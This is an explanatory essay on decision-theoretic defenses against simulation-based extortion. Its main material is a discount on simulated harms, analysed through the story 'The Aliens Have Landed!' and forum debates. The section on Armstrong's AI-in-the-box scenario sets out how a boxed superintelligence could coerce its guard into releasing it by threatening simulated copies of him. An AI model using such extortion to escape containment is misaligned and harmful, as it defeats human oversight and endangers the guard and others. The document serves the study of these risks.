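# Discounting harms inside simulations as a defense against simulation-based threats

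## Simulation-based threats and the proposal to discount them

A simulation-based threat is an attempt to extract something from an agent by threatening harm inside a computer simulation. The harm may fall on simulated people whom the target cares about, or the target may worry that it is one of the simulated people. Nobody can yet simulate a human being in enough detail to carry out such a threat, so for now the subject belongs to decision theory and to writing on the risks of advanced AI. Researchers in these areas ask what an agent with a lot of computing power could do to another agent whose values it knows. One defense they discuss is to build AI systems that care little or nothing about what happens inside simulations, on the theory that simulated harm would then give a threatener no leverage over them.

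### Simulations, threats and leverage

A simulation is a computation that models a world or a mind, possibly in enough detail for the mind to have experiences. *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (Saad, 2023) uses the word more broadly, for any system that someone designs to model another process. Most simulations in that sense, such as weather models and strategy games, presumably contain no minds. The troubling ones would, and the usual example is an emulated person, whose brain processes a computer reproduces in detail. Base reality is the world that is not a simulation. Since a simulated world can contain computers that run their own simulations, there may be many simulated worlds nested within a single base reality.

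A threat is a commitment to harm someone unless they comply, made in order to change what they do. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice announces that she will spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. She has no other use for the advertisements, so she gains only if Bob leaves. If he stays and she carries out the threat, she has wasted her money and Bob is worse off.

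Alice's leverage is how much she can get out of Bob, given what he values. If Bob does not mind bad publicity, threatening him with it gives her none. She also needs Bob to believe her, and AI may help with that. An AI agent that can bind itself to a promise makes a better partner, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that the ability to make credible commitments may also allow credible threats, and so make extortion easier.

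### Why simulated victims suit a threatener

Threatening harm to a million simulated people would probably take far fewer resources than threatening a million people in the ordinary world, which requires an army or a very large bomb. Saad expects digital minds to cost less to produce than biological ones and to process information much faster. He also observes that biology limits how many new victims a cruel ruler can create and how much each can suffer, and he sees no reason to think that digital minds would have the same limits.

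Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman hold in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one, and that a computation run in half the time still produces the same amount. If they are right, a threatener with a single emulated person on file could create as many victims as the hardware can run. At a thousand times normal speed, a simulated year of suffering would take under nine hours. This assumes that simulated minds can be conscious, which some philosophers deny.

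The victims are also hard to rescue. Police can surround a building with hostages in it, but Bostrom and Shulman write that digital minds could be "invisibly created, imprisoned, severely mistreated" within a computer. Saad adds that a large simulation might fit in a small physical space, or run on machines that outsiders cannot inspect.

Secrecy also makes the threat harder to believe, however. If nobody can find the hostages, nobody can confirm that they exist, and bluffing is easier than running the simulations. A threatener who wants to be believed therefore has to provide some evidence. Bostrom and Shulman imagine a digital inspector for law enforcement that examines private hardware, reports whether a crime is under way and then discards its memories of everything else. A threatener could presumably use the same idea to let the target's inspector confirm that the hostages exist without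 learning where they are.

### Hostage threats and location threats

Two quite different threats go under the heading of simulation, and a defense against one may do nothing about the other.

In a hostage threat, the threatener promises to harm simulated beings whom the target cares about. *A criminal tells a bank clerk that he has a thousand emulated persons on a server and will torture them unless she wires him money. She is in no danger herself, and if she pays, she pays for their sake.*

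A location threat works because the target cannot rule out being simulated by the threatener. *A criminal tells a bank clerk that he is running a thousand exact simulations of her at her desk, and that every simulated clerk who refuses to wire the money will suffer for it. Nothing she can see or remember tells her whether she is the original, so she has reason to pay for her own sake.*

Bostrom mentioned both in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), while discussing "mind crime", his term for the mistreatment of morally significant minds inside an AI's own computations. He wrote that a superintelligent AI might threaten to mistreat simulated minds to blackmail outsiders, or might create simulations to make outsiders unsure whether they are inside one. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary written for an online reading group on the book, lists blackmail and this uncertainty as separate reasons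 for simulating minds, and refers readers to the philosopher Adam Elga on both. In one thought experiment, aliens issue an ultimatum over a trillion tortured copies, which is a hostage threat. In another, a confined AI makes a location threat by telling its guard that he may be one of its simulations.

### The discount, and when an agent gives in

The proposed defense changes how an agent adds up value. Write V for the total value the agent assigns to an outcome, V_outside for the value of what happens outside simulations and V_inside for the value of what happens inside them. Then

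V = V_outside + δ·V_inside

where δ, the simulation discount, is a weight between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 the agent cares about simulated events as much as any others. At δ = 0 it ignores them. (A smaller δ therefore means a heavier discount.)

Suppose now that a threatener will harm N simulated victims, each by an amount h, unless the agent does something that costs c outside any simulation. The agent puts the probability of the harm at p₁ if it refuses. If it complies the probability is p₀, which need not be zero, since the threatener may break its word. In expectation, then:

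- refusing is worth −δ·p₁·N·h
- complying is worth −c − δ·p₀·N·h

Complying comes out ahead when the second number is larger than the first. Writing Δp for p₁ − p₀, the amount by which compliance lowers the chance of the harm, this happens when

Δp·δ·N·h > c

The left-hand side is the threatener's leverage, the largest loss it can impose before the agent would rather refuse. The derivation assumes that harms to different victims add up and that the agent considers this decision alone, ignoring what giving in may invite later.

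Suppose a threatener has a million copies of an emulated person and says it will put each of them through one day of severe pain. If the unit of harm is one such day for one person, N is 1,000,000 and h is 1. The threatener demands control of a hospital's computers, and the agent estimates that handing over control would do 5,000 units of harm to patients. The agent suspects a bluff and puts the chance of the torture at 3% if it refuses and 2% if it complies, so Δp is 0.01.

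| Victims (N) | Discount (δ) | Leverage (Δp·δ·N·h) | Cost of complying (c) | Does the agent give in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | Yes |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 1,000 | 5,000 | No |
| 10 million | 0.1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | Yes |
| 10 million | 0 | 0 | 5,000 | No |

Without a discount, the agent hands over the hospital because of a one-percentage-point difference in probability. A weight of δ = 0.1 protects the hospital until the threatener has more than 5 million victims, five times as many as in the original threat. If victims are as cheap to simulate as Saad expects, passing that number may take little more than renting more hardware. Any fixed δ above zero has such a break-even number, so only a weight of zero, or one that shrinks as the number of victims grows, protects against a threatener with unlimited computing power.

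The discount is also supposed to deter threats. A threatener who knows that the agent does not care about simulated harm has no reason to make the threat, and then nobody suffers. But Oesterheld and colleagues stress that when designers change an agent's goals to protect it in bargaining, the other side must trust that the new goals are real. An agent that says it is indifferent to simulated torture has an obvious motive to lie. If a trial run takes almost no resources, a threatener with doubts may well try anyway, and the simulated victims then suffer while the agent gives their suffering no weight.

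### Disbelief and refusal

An agent may ignore a simulation-based threat because it thinks the threat improbable, without discounting simulated harms at all. Disbelief lowers Δp and leaves δ unchanged. It is a judgment about facts, so evidence can change it; if the threatener lets an inspector look at the server, p₁ goes up and a sceptic may start to comply. An agent with δ = 0 can believe the threat completely and still do nothing. In the inequality, Δp and δ multiply the same quantity, so a threatener can make up for doubt or a partial discount by adding victims, unless the agent's doubt grows in step with the number claimed.

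An agent may also refuse as a matter of policy, even if it cares about simulated people at full weight and believes the threat. It has committed never to give in, and it expects threateners to foresee this and leave it alone. Oesterheld and colleagues treat such a commitment as a separate approach from giving an agent new goals. The policy helps the agent by making threats rarer. When it fails to deter a threat, refusing leads to a worse outcome by the agent's own values. In the first row of the table, an agent that refuses on principle gives up 10,000 units of expected protection to save 5,000.

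An agent that refuses threats and one that discounts simulated harms behave the same way when threatened, but they can behave differently when the harm would be accidental. Suppose a faulty program, rather than the criminal, might run the same million people through the same day of pain, and a repair at cost c would lower the chance of this by one percentage point. The refuser, with δ = 1, pays for the repair. The discounter, with δ = 0.1, does not, for the same reason it turned down the ransom. The condition Δp·δ·N·h > c has no term for a threatener, so the discount applies to accidents as well as threats. A refusal policy applies only to threats, but it needs a workable test for what counts as one. The natural test is whether the party would have done the harm anyway if it had nothing to gain from the target, and the agent never observes that situation.

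### Threats that nobody sends

A threat may not need a message if each side can work out what the other would do. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, studied games in which one player can spend resources to simulate the other, as might be possible with an AI whose source code is available. They proved that this sometimes helps both players and sometimes leaves both worse off. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) considers agents that cannot affect each other. Each can still treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent chooses, and under several decision theories it should act on that evidence. Such dealings are called acausal. In an acausal hostage threat, roughly, civilization A predicts that civilization B would make concessions to spare simulated people. B predicts that A would torture them if it made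 none, so B concedes in its own part of the universe, although neither has sent a message. The obstacles to such a threat look severe. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reprints a 2014 statement by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that carrying out the threat afterwards uses up resources and gains nothing. The threatener would much prefer that the target merely believe the threat, so the target needs very detailed knowledge of the threatener to have good reason to believe it. Yudkowsky thought nobody on Earth had such knowledge, though two AI agents that knew each other well enough might. The post also cites the researcher Andrew Critch, who expects distant agents to rely on short proofs about each other's behavior because simulations would take far more resources. His point is about how agents would predict one another, not about whether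 the threatened harm would take place in a simulation.

### Which events count as inside

The formula for V does not specify which events count as "inside" a simulation. Under an absolute rule, the agent discounts everything that happens outside base reality, including events in its own world if that world is simulated. Under a relative rule, it discounts only events in simulations that run inside its own world. The two rules are equivalent for an agent certain of being in base reality, but they differ for the bank clerk facing a location threat. A relative rule leaves her own suffering at full weight wherever she is, so it protects her only against hostage threats. An absolute rule also discounts what she stands to lose if she turns out to be one of the copies.

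An absolute rule still leaves some leverage. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) describes AI agents that simulate their own game before playing it, with each simulation containing another. Every agent is assumed to care only about its effect on the real world, which amounts to an absolute rule with δ = 0. No agent can tell which level it is on. An agent gains from defecting only in reality, but an agent that defects is almost certainly in a simulation, where the level above can see it. Mutual cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium. But the strategy that supports it, which punishes any departure from the agreed pattern, can also enforce an unfair pattern. For example, one agent can require the other to let itself be exploited whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by ten. The victim places no value on simulated events, but it still has something to lose in base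 reality, and what it does in a simulation affects how the other agent treats it there.

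## A trillion tortured copies: the story "The Aliens Have Landed!"

In the short story "The Aliens Have Landed!", which LessWrong readers were discussing by May 2011, there are a trillion hostages, compared with a thousand in the bank example, and the ransom is the human race. In this hostage threat, nobody suspects that Earth itself is a simulation, so the absolute and relative rules lead to the same decision and only the size of δ matters.

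### The ultimatum

A few years before the story opens, some people broke into a laboratory, copied their brain states into a computer and posted the files on the internet. Somebody then sent the data over an unencrypted wireless link, and aliens picked it up with radio telescopes. The aliens arrive on Earth as 2,376 black spheres, each two inches across, which sit still and turn sunlight into heat. They have made a trillion copies of the uploaded people and will torture the copies inside the spheres until all ten billion humans build death camps and march into them. The aliens promise to replace each sphere that humans destroy with two more in the outer Solar System, where nobody will find them.

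General Thud's assistant, Fred, wakes him and urges him to surrender. Fred has videos of the torture, and analysis of the spheres and the aliens' engineering diagrams has convinced him that the threat is real. There are a hundred copies for every living human, and Fred considers the torture much worse than death, so he calculates that total utility is higher if everyone on Earth dies. Thud, who has already crushed one sphere by accident, agrees that the video shows torture, but he fires Fred and goes back to bed.

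In a second scene Fred, now a short-order cook, tells an analyst named Michael about his nightmares. Michael observes that Thud also knows about the torture and doesn't seem to care. Fred can't find a logical inconsistency in Thud's position, and he admits he would prefer the aliens to have less power over him. Michael hands him a written procedure for changing one's own preferences, and the story ends before Fred decides whether to use it.

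### How small the weight has to be

Write d for the badness of one death and h for the badness of what one copy goes through. Surrender costs 10¹⁰·d and refusal costs δ·10¹²·h. Suppose, as Fred does, that surrender is certain to stop the torture and that refusal is certain to prolong it, so that Δp is 1. Thud is then right to refuse when

δ·10¹²·h < 10¹⁰·d, which means δ < 0.01·(d/h)

If the torture and a death are equally bad, an agent will refuse the aliens' demand if it gives a simulated person less than 0.01 of an ordinary person's weight. If the torture is a thousand times worse, the weight has to be below 0.00001. An agent that discounted heavily, counting a simulated person as a thousandth of an ordinary one, would still march into the camps in the second case.

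Fred trusts the aliens to keep their word, though. Several commenters asked why anyone would expect them to do so once humanity was dead, and one asked what would stop them from deleting the copies. Accounting for this doubt means dividing the threshold by Δp, the amount by which surrendering lowers the probability of torture. If Δp is only one percentage point, the threshold rises a hundredfold, to 0.001 for the very bad torture and to 1 for torture no worse than death. In the second case, even an agent with no discount at all only breaks even by surrendering.

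Like the threatener in the hospital example, the aliens can offset the discount by adding copies. Suppose Thud's successor uses a weight of 0.000001 and torture is a thousand times worse than death. With Δp back at 1, a trillion copies then count for as much as a billion deaths, and he refuses. He would break even at ten trillion copies. At the same number of copies per sphere, that takes about 24,000 spheres, which would fit in a small delivery van. Fighting back may also help the aliens. If humans destroyed all 2,376 spheres and the 4,752 replacements ran the same program, the number of victims would double and the break-even δ would halve.

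A weight that shrinks as N grows can solve this problem, but it has to shrink fast enough. Take δ = 1/√N. At a trillion copies this is 0.000001, and the agent refuses. But the weighted number of victims, δ·N, equals √N, which still rises without limit, and at a hundred trillion copies the agent is back at the break-even point. To keep δ·N under a fixed ceiling, the weight must eventually fall at least as fast as 1/N. (A cap on total utility is one way to produce such a ceiling.)

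The height of the ceiling also matters. If the agent never counts more than a million copies' worth of this torture, no number of copies can outweigh a billion deaths. The agent will refuse to give up ten billion lives, but it will give up 900 million. To resist small demands too, it needs a ceiling close to zero.

A ceiling that depends only on the number of victims is not enough, because a threatener can also raise h. In a more recent story on the same forum, captors hold a single upload of a man's son and demand the key to software that his country's defense relies on. He refuses at first, because a few hours of one person's suffering cannot outweigh hundreds of thousands of lives. The captors then tell him that the torture will last for trillions of simulated hours, and he starts typing the key. A ceiling based on the number of victims would not have helped him, since there was only one.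 The ceiling therefore has to apply to the whole weighted harm, δ·N·h.

### Caring and giving in

Readers can take the story as a *reductio ad absurdum* showing that caring about simulated people is a mistake because it leads to the death camps. One commenter replied that the absurd ending depends on two assumptions, that Fred cares about distant strangers and that he follows a decision rule that gives in to extortion, and that the story gives no reason to blame the caring. Another compared the focus on caring to deciding whether to cross a road by checking if the minute is a prime number, while ignoring the traffic lights. This commenter argued that the decision should depend on how a readiness to surrender affects the chance of receiving the ultimatum. Humanity should surrender if it has no effect, but refuse if the aliens would be sufficiently less likely to threaten people who refuse.

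"Sufficiently" can be given a number. Let s be the probability that the aliens threaten a population that would surrender, and r the probability that they threaten one that would refuse. Suppose also that they always carry out the threat when they meet a refusal. A policy of surrender then costs s·10¹⁰·d in expectation and a policy of refusal costs r·10¹²·h. Refusal is the better policy, for an agent that cares about the copies at full weight, when

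r/s < 0.01·(d/h)

The right-hand side is the same as the break-even discount. Without discounting anyone, refusal is justified only if the policy makes threats at least a hundred times rarer, or 100,000 times rarer if the torture is a thousand times worse than death. That is a lot of deterrence to expect from aliens who know humanity mainly through an intercepted file. The requirement is weaker if the aliens usually back down. If they torture the copies after only one refusal in a thousand, a hundredfold reduction is enough even when the torture is a thousand times worse than death. In the discussion, a defender of the decision-rule approach conceded that nobody had fully solved the problem, but thought it was too early to give up caring while such approaches still looked promising.

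Others argued from reputation: a government that pays hijackers can expect more hijackings, so paying costs more than the ransom itself. In reply, a commenter cited John Nash's 1953 model of bargaining between two rational parties. In the commenter's summary, a party should ignore a threat that would hurt the threatener too much to carry out, but resisting a credible one is irrational. Torturing copies on solar-powered hardware presumably takes few enough resources for the threat to be credible. The reputation argument is also weak here because surrender leaves no humans alive to suffer from a bad reputation. It would be stronger if the aliens had asked for something smaller, or if Thud cared about the next planet on their route.

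A policy of refusing threats needs a way to identify them, which is hard to define. The post *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* compares each offer with a default in which the other party does nothing strategic. In blackmail, both of the target's remaining options are worse than the default, while in ordinary trade the deal is better than the default. Since the default is no longer possible once the offer arrives, the post tentatively suggests that "blackmail" may simply be how it feels from the inside when the mind has concluded that it should not cooperate.

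A commenter on the story illustrated the difficulty of distinguishing trade from extortion with a neighbor who wants $10 to turn his music down. His offer is a trade if he plays it loud because he loves it and extortion if he does so to collect the money, but the person next door faces the same choice either way.

One reader proposed a version of the story without a threat. Aliens who are about to trade niobium for cobalt reveal that they keep billions of cloned human miners. The miners are generally treated well, and the aliens offer to give them ice cream too if humanity sends the cobalt and forgoes the niobium. Refusing extortion doesn't help here because this is an offer, not a threat. If the miners were simulated, an agent with δ = 0 would reject the offer, just as it rejects the ultimatum. The reader thought the example showed how crazy it is to care about other minds merely because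 they exist. But a person who does care about the miners gets something in return for the niobium, while Fred can hardly say he gets anything from the death camps.

### Why the aliens might try anyway

Even if humanity did stop caring, one commenter pointed out, the aliens might doubt the change, and it costs them nothing to try.

Suppose the aliens give probability a to the target's surrendering. They gain G if it does, lose L if it fights back instead, and spend k on the attempt either way. Trying pays when

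a·G > k + (1 − a)·L

Suppose Earth is worth a million units to the aliens and making the threat uses up one. If a target that does not surrender merely ignores them, L is zero and they should try whenever a is above one in a million. Thud's indifference lowers a, but it would have to lower it to about one in a million to deter them. If the target would instead inflict a loss of a million units, the aliens should try only if the chance of surrender is better than even. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, an article on a website about risks of suffering on a very large scale, lists a high ratio of possible gain to possible loss as one of the conditions for successful extortion.

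The commenter therefore wanted a decision rule that goes to war with extortionists instead of just ignoring them. This is a fair criticism of Thud, though it applies equally to someone who cares about the copies but does nothing beyond refusing to pay. The two differ in their motives for fighting. An agent with δ = 0 gains nothing by rescuing the copies, so a war would only protect it from threats that do not work on it anyway. An agent that cares about the copies has a reason to attempt a rescue, perhaps by hacking the spheres, as one reader proposed. It may also want to go to war to protect the aliens' future victims, as another reader argued.

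A third suggestion was to retaliate. The aliens have handed over their own engineering diagrams, so humanity could simulate trillions of them and torture the simulations until the real aliens stop. This works only if the aliens care about simulations of themselves, and it creates a second population of victims.

A discount does weaken the threat in one respect. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, from the same website, extortion works well only if the threat hurts the target much more than it hurts the threatener. Torture in the spheres hurts Fred badly, but by Thud's own values it does not hurt him at all. If the aliens could see that Thud gives the torture zero weight, *a* would also be zero, and even an attempt that used no resources would gain them nothing. In the story, however, they appear to have sent their ultimatum without checking.

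### Clones, pebble heaps and a rabbit

Several commenters doubted that simulation had anything to do with the problem. One proposed a version in which the aliens kidnap 90% of humanity and order the remaining 10% to kill themselves. Others asked whether it would matter if the aliens tortured clones grown from human DNA, or if they threatened to exterminate China and Fred cared about China while Thud did not. One of them wrote that caring about anything means possibly sacrificing something else for it, and that a rock has no problems because it cares about nothing.

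These cases show that hostage threats work with physical victims. Simulation changes the number of victims and how easily more can be added. In the kidnapping, one billion people must die to save nine billion hostages, so the break-even weight on a hostage is about 0.11·(d/h). The aliens cannot go far beyond nine billion because they have taken nearly everyone. They could with clones, but a trillion clones would weigh roughly 60 billion tonnes and need feeding, whereas all 2,376 spheres would fit in a large chest freezer.

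So the argument for a discount is about victims who take few resources to make, whether or not they are simulated. One reader asked whether Fred was supposed to change his values so that he no longer cared about people who are easy to make. If growing clones became as easy as copying a file, the same reasoning would recommend a discount on clones. If simulating a person took a power station, a discount on simulations would hardly be necessary. The ease of making victims explains why it is dangerous to care about them, but it has no obvious bearing on how much their suffering matters.

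Another commenter extended the point to preferences in general. If someone dislikes the existence of heaps with a non-prime number of pebbles, aliens can build vast numbers of them on their home planet and send photographs until the person gives in. By the story's reasoning, it is then stupid to care about pebble heaps, and by extension, the farther away something is, the stupider it is to care about it.

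The same thing happens with a single victim. *Saving Toby*, Sachs's article about extortion and the right to destroy, describes a website from the spring of 2005 whose owner posted pictures of a pet rabbit and announced that he would have it butchered and eat it on June 30 unless readers sent him $50,000. By early May he claimed to have raised more than $28,000. The rabbit apparently survived the deadline, but the owner replaced the demand for $50,000 with one for 100,000 purchases. The threat required only a rabbit, a website and the possibility of paying a butcher. Anyone who didn't care about rabbits was immune to it, but few people would advise the donors to stop caring. It is more natural to advise them not to pay, especially since the payments did not end the demands.

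Someone might try to distinguish simulated people from distant physical ones by whether they can affect the target's life. In the discussion, one participant defended caring about China because one can travel there and back, so events there may affect the rest of one's life. Another replied with the example of a paralyzed man who has two weeks to live. If he presses a button, he receives a dollar, and a billion people in China die horribly after his own death. Nothing that happens to them can affect him, but it would be strange to call pressing the button the only sane choice. Most people who would refuse to press it already care about people who will never be of any use to them, so they need a different reason to disregard simulated people.

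One commenter argued from responsibility. The aliens are doing the torturing, so they are guilty, and humanity should try to end the suffering without acting as though it had caused it. This would excuse Thud even if the spheres held flesh-and-blood prisoners, so a discount on simulations adds nothing. Another reader thought Thud's job was reason enough to refuse, because a general has to do what is best for the people of Earth, and one who gives in to simulated torture shows others that Earth can be robbed. On that view, Thud could have nightmares like Fred's and still refuse.

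### The copies after Thud goes back to bed

The aliens evidently carry out their threat. In the second scene, Fred has nightmares about people still suffering in the spheres, and Michael assumes that Thud knows about them. With δ = 0, Thud's total for the simulated world is zero whether or not the copies are in agony. If the copies count fully and their torture is a thousand times worse than death, the harm to them from his refusal equals 10¹⁵ deaths, 100,000 times the harm of surrender. Neither total changes what the copies go through, but their moral standing determines which is closer to the truth.

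The aliens may have a reason to continue even after Thud has shown that he does not care. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* explains that an extorter with twenty targets has to convince them that the threats are serious, and carrying out a threat against one target is a way to convince the others. If the aliens have other planets to visit, they could torture the copies to convince civilizations more like Fred. A discount held by Earth alone would then protect Earth but not the copies. If every civilization were known to ignore simulated harm, the aliens would have no one to convince by torturing them.

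### Fred's reluctance to change

When Michael suggests that Fred could modify himself to stop caring about simulations, Fred answers, "But I don't want to!" Michael asks whether Fred had wanted to start caring, and Fred says it just happened as he grew up.

This is a weak argument for Fred to change his values. His concern for physical people presumably also just happened as he grew up, and Michael's question would undermine that concern just as much. The consistency of Thud's values doesn't mean Fred should adopt them either, since Fred would find plenty of consistent sets of values horrible.

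Fred has good reason to refuse. Yudkowsky often uses the example of Gandhi, who would turn down a pill that made him want to murder people, because he judges the pill by the values he has before taking it. By Fred's present values, sleeping well while a trillion people suffer is no better than sleeping badly while they do. One commenter argued that if Fred wants his future preferences satisfied, whatever they are, he should modify himself to want the universe to be exactly as it already is, but if he wants his current preferences satisfied, he probably shouldn't modify himself at all.

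The exception is when the change prevents the harm. An agent that cares about simulated people has reason to stop caring if threateners will notice and leave those people alone. The change would have to make threats rarer by the same factor as a policy of refusal. Fred's cannot, because the aliens have already made their threat and he no longer works for the man who decides how to answer it. Michael's procedure would cure Fred's nightmares and perhaps make him harder to manipulate another time, but it would not save any of the copies.

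The designer of an AI system is in a better position than Fred, because the designer can set the system's values, and possibly let others inspect them, before anyone threatens it. A designer who cares about simulated people still has to weigh the threats a discount would deter against the suffering the system would then ignore. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* warns that changing one's goals is usually disadvantageous, and proposes adding an unimportant goal for threateners to target, which would leave the system's other goals unchanged.

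## Threats to an agent that may itself be simulated

Fred and Thud disagree about the people inside the spheres, but neither wonders whether he is one of them. In 2010 Stuart Armstrong, who studies the risks of advanced AI, posted a thought experiment on LessWrong in which the person making the decision has to consider that possibility.

### The AI in the box

Dave guards a superintelligent AI on an isolated computer and can talk to it only through a text terminal. After failing to persuade him to release it, the AI says that unless he lets it out, it will create several million perfect conscious copies of him. It says it will start them all in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago, replay his experiences since then, and inflict a thousand subjective years of torture on each copy that decides not to release it. It then asks Dave how sure he is that he is not one of the copies.

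Until that last question, this is a hostage threat, and Dave can ignore it if he does not care about his copies. The question makes it a location threat. If a million copies have his memories and are looking at the same terminal, he should apparently think it a million times more likely that he is one of them than that he is the original. The philosopher Adam Elga had defended this way of assigning probabilities with a similar case, in which Dr. Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga argued that Dr. Evil should think himself as likely to be the duplicate as the original, and that he ought to surrender.

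Indifference to other people does not help Dave, because the pain he now fears is his own. A relative rule does not help him either, because it never discounts an agent's own suffering.

Suppose he follows an absolute rule instead. Write D for the loss if the original releases the AI, h for the badness of the torture and N for the number of copies, so that the chance of being the original is 1/(N + 1). In expectation:

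- releasing the AI costs D/(N + 1)
- refusing costs δ·h·N/(N + 1)

Dave should refuse when δ·N·h < D. Thud's condition had the same form, although his case put a trillion people at risk and Dave fears for only one person. Once N is large, adding copies hardly changes the chance that Dave is a copy, but it keeps reducing the chance that his decision releases a real AI. A selfish person facing a location threat therefore responds to the number of copies much as Fred did.

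Selfishness makes this threat more effective. Suppose Dave considers the AI's release as bad as ten billion deaths, and the torture of one copy a thousand times worse than one death. Torturing three million copies is then as bad as three billion deaths, so he refuses even without a discount. If he instead cares only about himself and expects the freed AI to kill him, D is a single death, and he refuses only if δ is below about one in three billion.

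With δ = 0, only the case in which he is the original counts. In that case, releasing the AI is a catastrophe and refusing brings no torture, so he refuses. The copies reason identically and refuse too, and the AI tortures them. One commenter accepted this outcome, and would stand by it even knowing that all but one of the people making the judgment were simulations. This is a lot to ask of a person, since the thought that its agony does not count would be little comfort to a copy being tortured. It is easier to imagine an AI accepting the outcome if it cares only about, for example, the patients of a real hospital.

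### Whether the copies exist

The AI's copies of Dave need not be accurate, because a simulated guard with invented memories has no original to compare himself with and cannot tell that the AI got Dave wrong. Many readers did not believe the AI because it knows Dave only through a text terminal. One reader compared reconstructing him from small talk to compressing a high-definition film into a few hundred bytes.

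Time is a more serious difficulty. If the real Dave reaches the reset button in ten seconds, the AI has to fit a thousand years of torture into those ten seconds, which means running millions of minds at about three billion times normal speed. The AI can avoid this by simulating the conversation and torturing the copies who refused before it speaks to the original, so that the reset comes too late. It could also promise to torture them later, if it ever escapes by some other route. The AI's statement that it *would* create copies doesn't show that none exist yet, as one reader thought, because a copy would read the same sentence.

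Another reader asked what would happen if a human made the threat. In this version, someone says he will imagine your whole life in realistic detail, up to the moment he asks you for $100, and will imagine torturing you if you don't pay. Hardly anyone would pay, because hardly anyone believes that imagined people feel pain. So the threat depends on what Dave believes about the AI's abilities, and he can reasonably start from the fact that it is stuck in a box.

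### A guard who always refuses

Yudkowsky replied to Armstrong that he always presses the reset button in situations like this and therefore will never be in one. An AI that can simulate him well enough to make the threat will see that he presses the button. It has no reason to run the copies, since the attempt would only get it switched off.

This reply works better against a location threat than against a hostage threat. The aliens in the short story could torture uploaded strangers without knowing how Thud would respond, but an AI that makes exact copies of Dave can hardly avoid finding out what Dave will do. The reply is weaker against an AI that makes rough copies. These may be good enough to make Dave doubt where he is but still leave the AI unsure of his policy, in which case it may make the threat anyway.

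An AI might also commit first to threatening and torturing everyone, whatever their policy, in which case Dave's refusal no longer protects him. One commenter concluded that the advantage goes to whichever side first makes its commitment known. Another asked why Dave would check the AI's commitment, given that he is better off if the AI cannot make a believable one. Someone suggested that the AI could also have committed to punishing anyone who declines to look. But Dave would need a reason to believe in that commitment before looking, so the same problem arises again.

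Another suggestion was for Dave to counter the AI's threat with simulations of his own. He commits to asking a friendly superintelligence, if humanity ever has one, to spend a good part of a galaxy's resources simulating this moment and to give every copy who refuses a surprise party followed by a blissful life. The boxed AI has perhaps a cubic meter of hardware, so a simulated guard is much more likely to be headed for the party than for the torture. Dave can refuse without discounting simulated harms if the party copies outnumber the others by enough. If the torture is a thousand times as bad as the bliss is good, the ratio must be more than a thousand to one.

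### Nelson's plan to deter a rogue AI

Humans could use the same method to pressure an AI. David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) traces this idea to Rolf Nelson, who proposed it on the SL4 message board in 2007. In Nelson's plan, humans promise that if they build a friendly superintelligence, they will use it to simulate the rogue AIs that might have arisen instead. They will switch off any simulated rogue that destroys its humans and let any that spares them reach its goal. A real rogue AI cannot tell whether it is in one of these simulations, so it has a reason to leave people alone.

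In a later LessWrong discussion of the plan, one participant could not see why anyone would give in to such a threat and would always answer "Bring on the torture!" The participant reasoned that the threatener cannot carry out the threat in base reality, and that in a simulation a bit of torture is worth enduring because what matters is the original's success. Another reader expressed this attitude as a formula in which the agent maximizes real utility + 0.001 × simulated utility. The reader's example was an agent that has a 50% chance of being simulated and must either comply with a demand or defy it.

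| Choice | Payoff if real | Payoff if simulated | Expected value at δ = 1 | Expected value at δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | −10 | +10 | 0 | −4.995 |
| Defy | +50 | −100 | −25 | 24.95 |

Without a discount, complying wins by 25. With a discount of 0.001 the simulated payoffs nearly vanish, and defying wins by almost 30. The two choices are equally good when

−10 + 10δ = 50 − 100δ, which gives δ = 6/11, or about 0.55

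The agent has 60 to gain by defying if it is real and 110 to lose if it is not. Since the chances are even, it needs only a mild discount. But a 50% chance corresponds to one simulation for every original. If there are N simulations per original and the agent considers itself equally likely to be any of them, the simulated payoffs count N times as heavily and the break-even discount falls to

δ = 6/(11N)

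The weight of 0.001 therefore fails beyond about 545 simulations. Against the million copies of the boxed AI, the agent would need a weight below 0.00000055. As with hostages, any fixed weight δ above zero fails against a threatener who can run enough simulations. However, the threat works only if the agent believes the simulations exist. If the agent puts its chance of being simulated below 6/17, or about 35%, it refuses the demand even when it gives simulated harms full weight.

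The reader admitted to choosing both the 50% and the 0.001 arbitrarily, but noticed that the formula resembles Nash's solution to bargaining problems, in which two parties maximize U₁ + µU₂. There the bargaining problem determines µ, as the rate at which the parties can exchange one's utility for the other's, but nothing similar determines δ. A designer who chooses 0.001 is assuming that nobody will run more than a few hundred simulations when the stakes look like those in the table, but the threatener decides how many to run.

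The participant who welcomed the torture cared mostly about base reality because accomplishments depend on real constraints, and whoever runs a simulation can edit its contents at will. Curing a simulated patient may accomplish nothing if the simulator can restore the disease. Other benefits, such as pleasure, are just as good in a perfect simulation. This is a decent argument for discounting simulated accomplishments, but it doesn't apply to torture, which hurts just as much in a simulation. It therefore supports a discount in an AI that wants to get something done, but gives Dave no reason to stop fearing the pain.

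### Goals that a simulation can satisfy

In the discussion of Nelson's plan, the rogue AI wants to finish an enormous computation and turn the Earth into computer hardware for it. One commenter objected that it makes no difference to such an AI whether its world is simulated. If a simulated AI finishes the computation, a physical machine somewhere has carried it out and the result is as real as any other, so being switched off halfway is a real loss.

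The effect of a discount is unclear here, because the same event is both a simulated success and a physical process in base reality. The participant who wanted to discount simulations suggested that a coherent version of the goal would have a physical meaning, such as storing the answer in a particular medium. A designer could write the goal that way. Otherwise, the AI might count the computation as part of V_outside and remain fully open to the threat, even with δ = 0.

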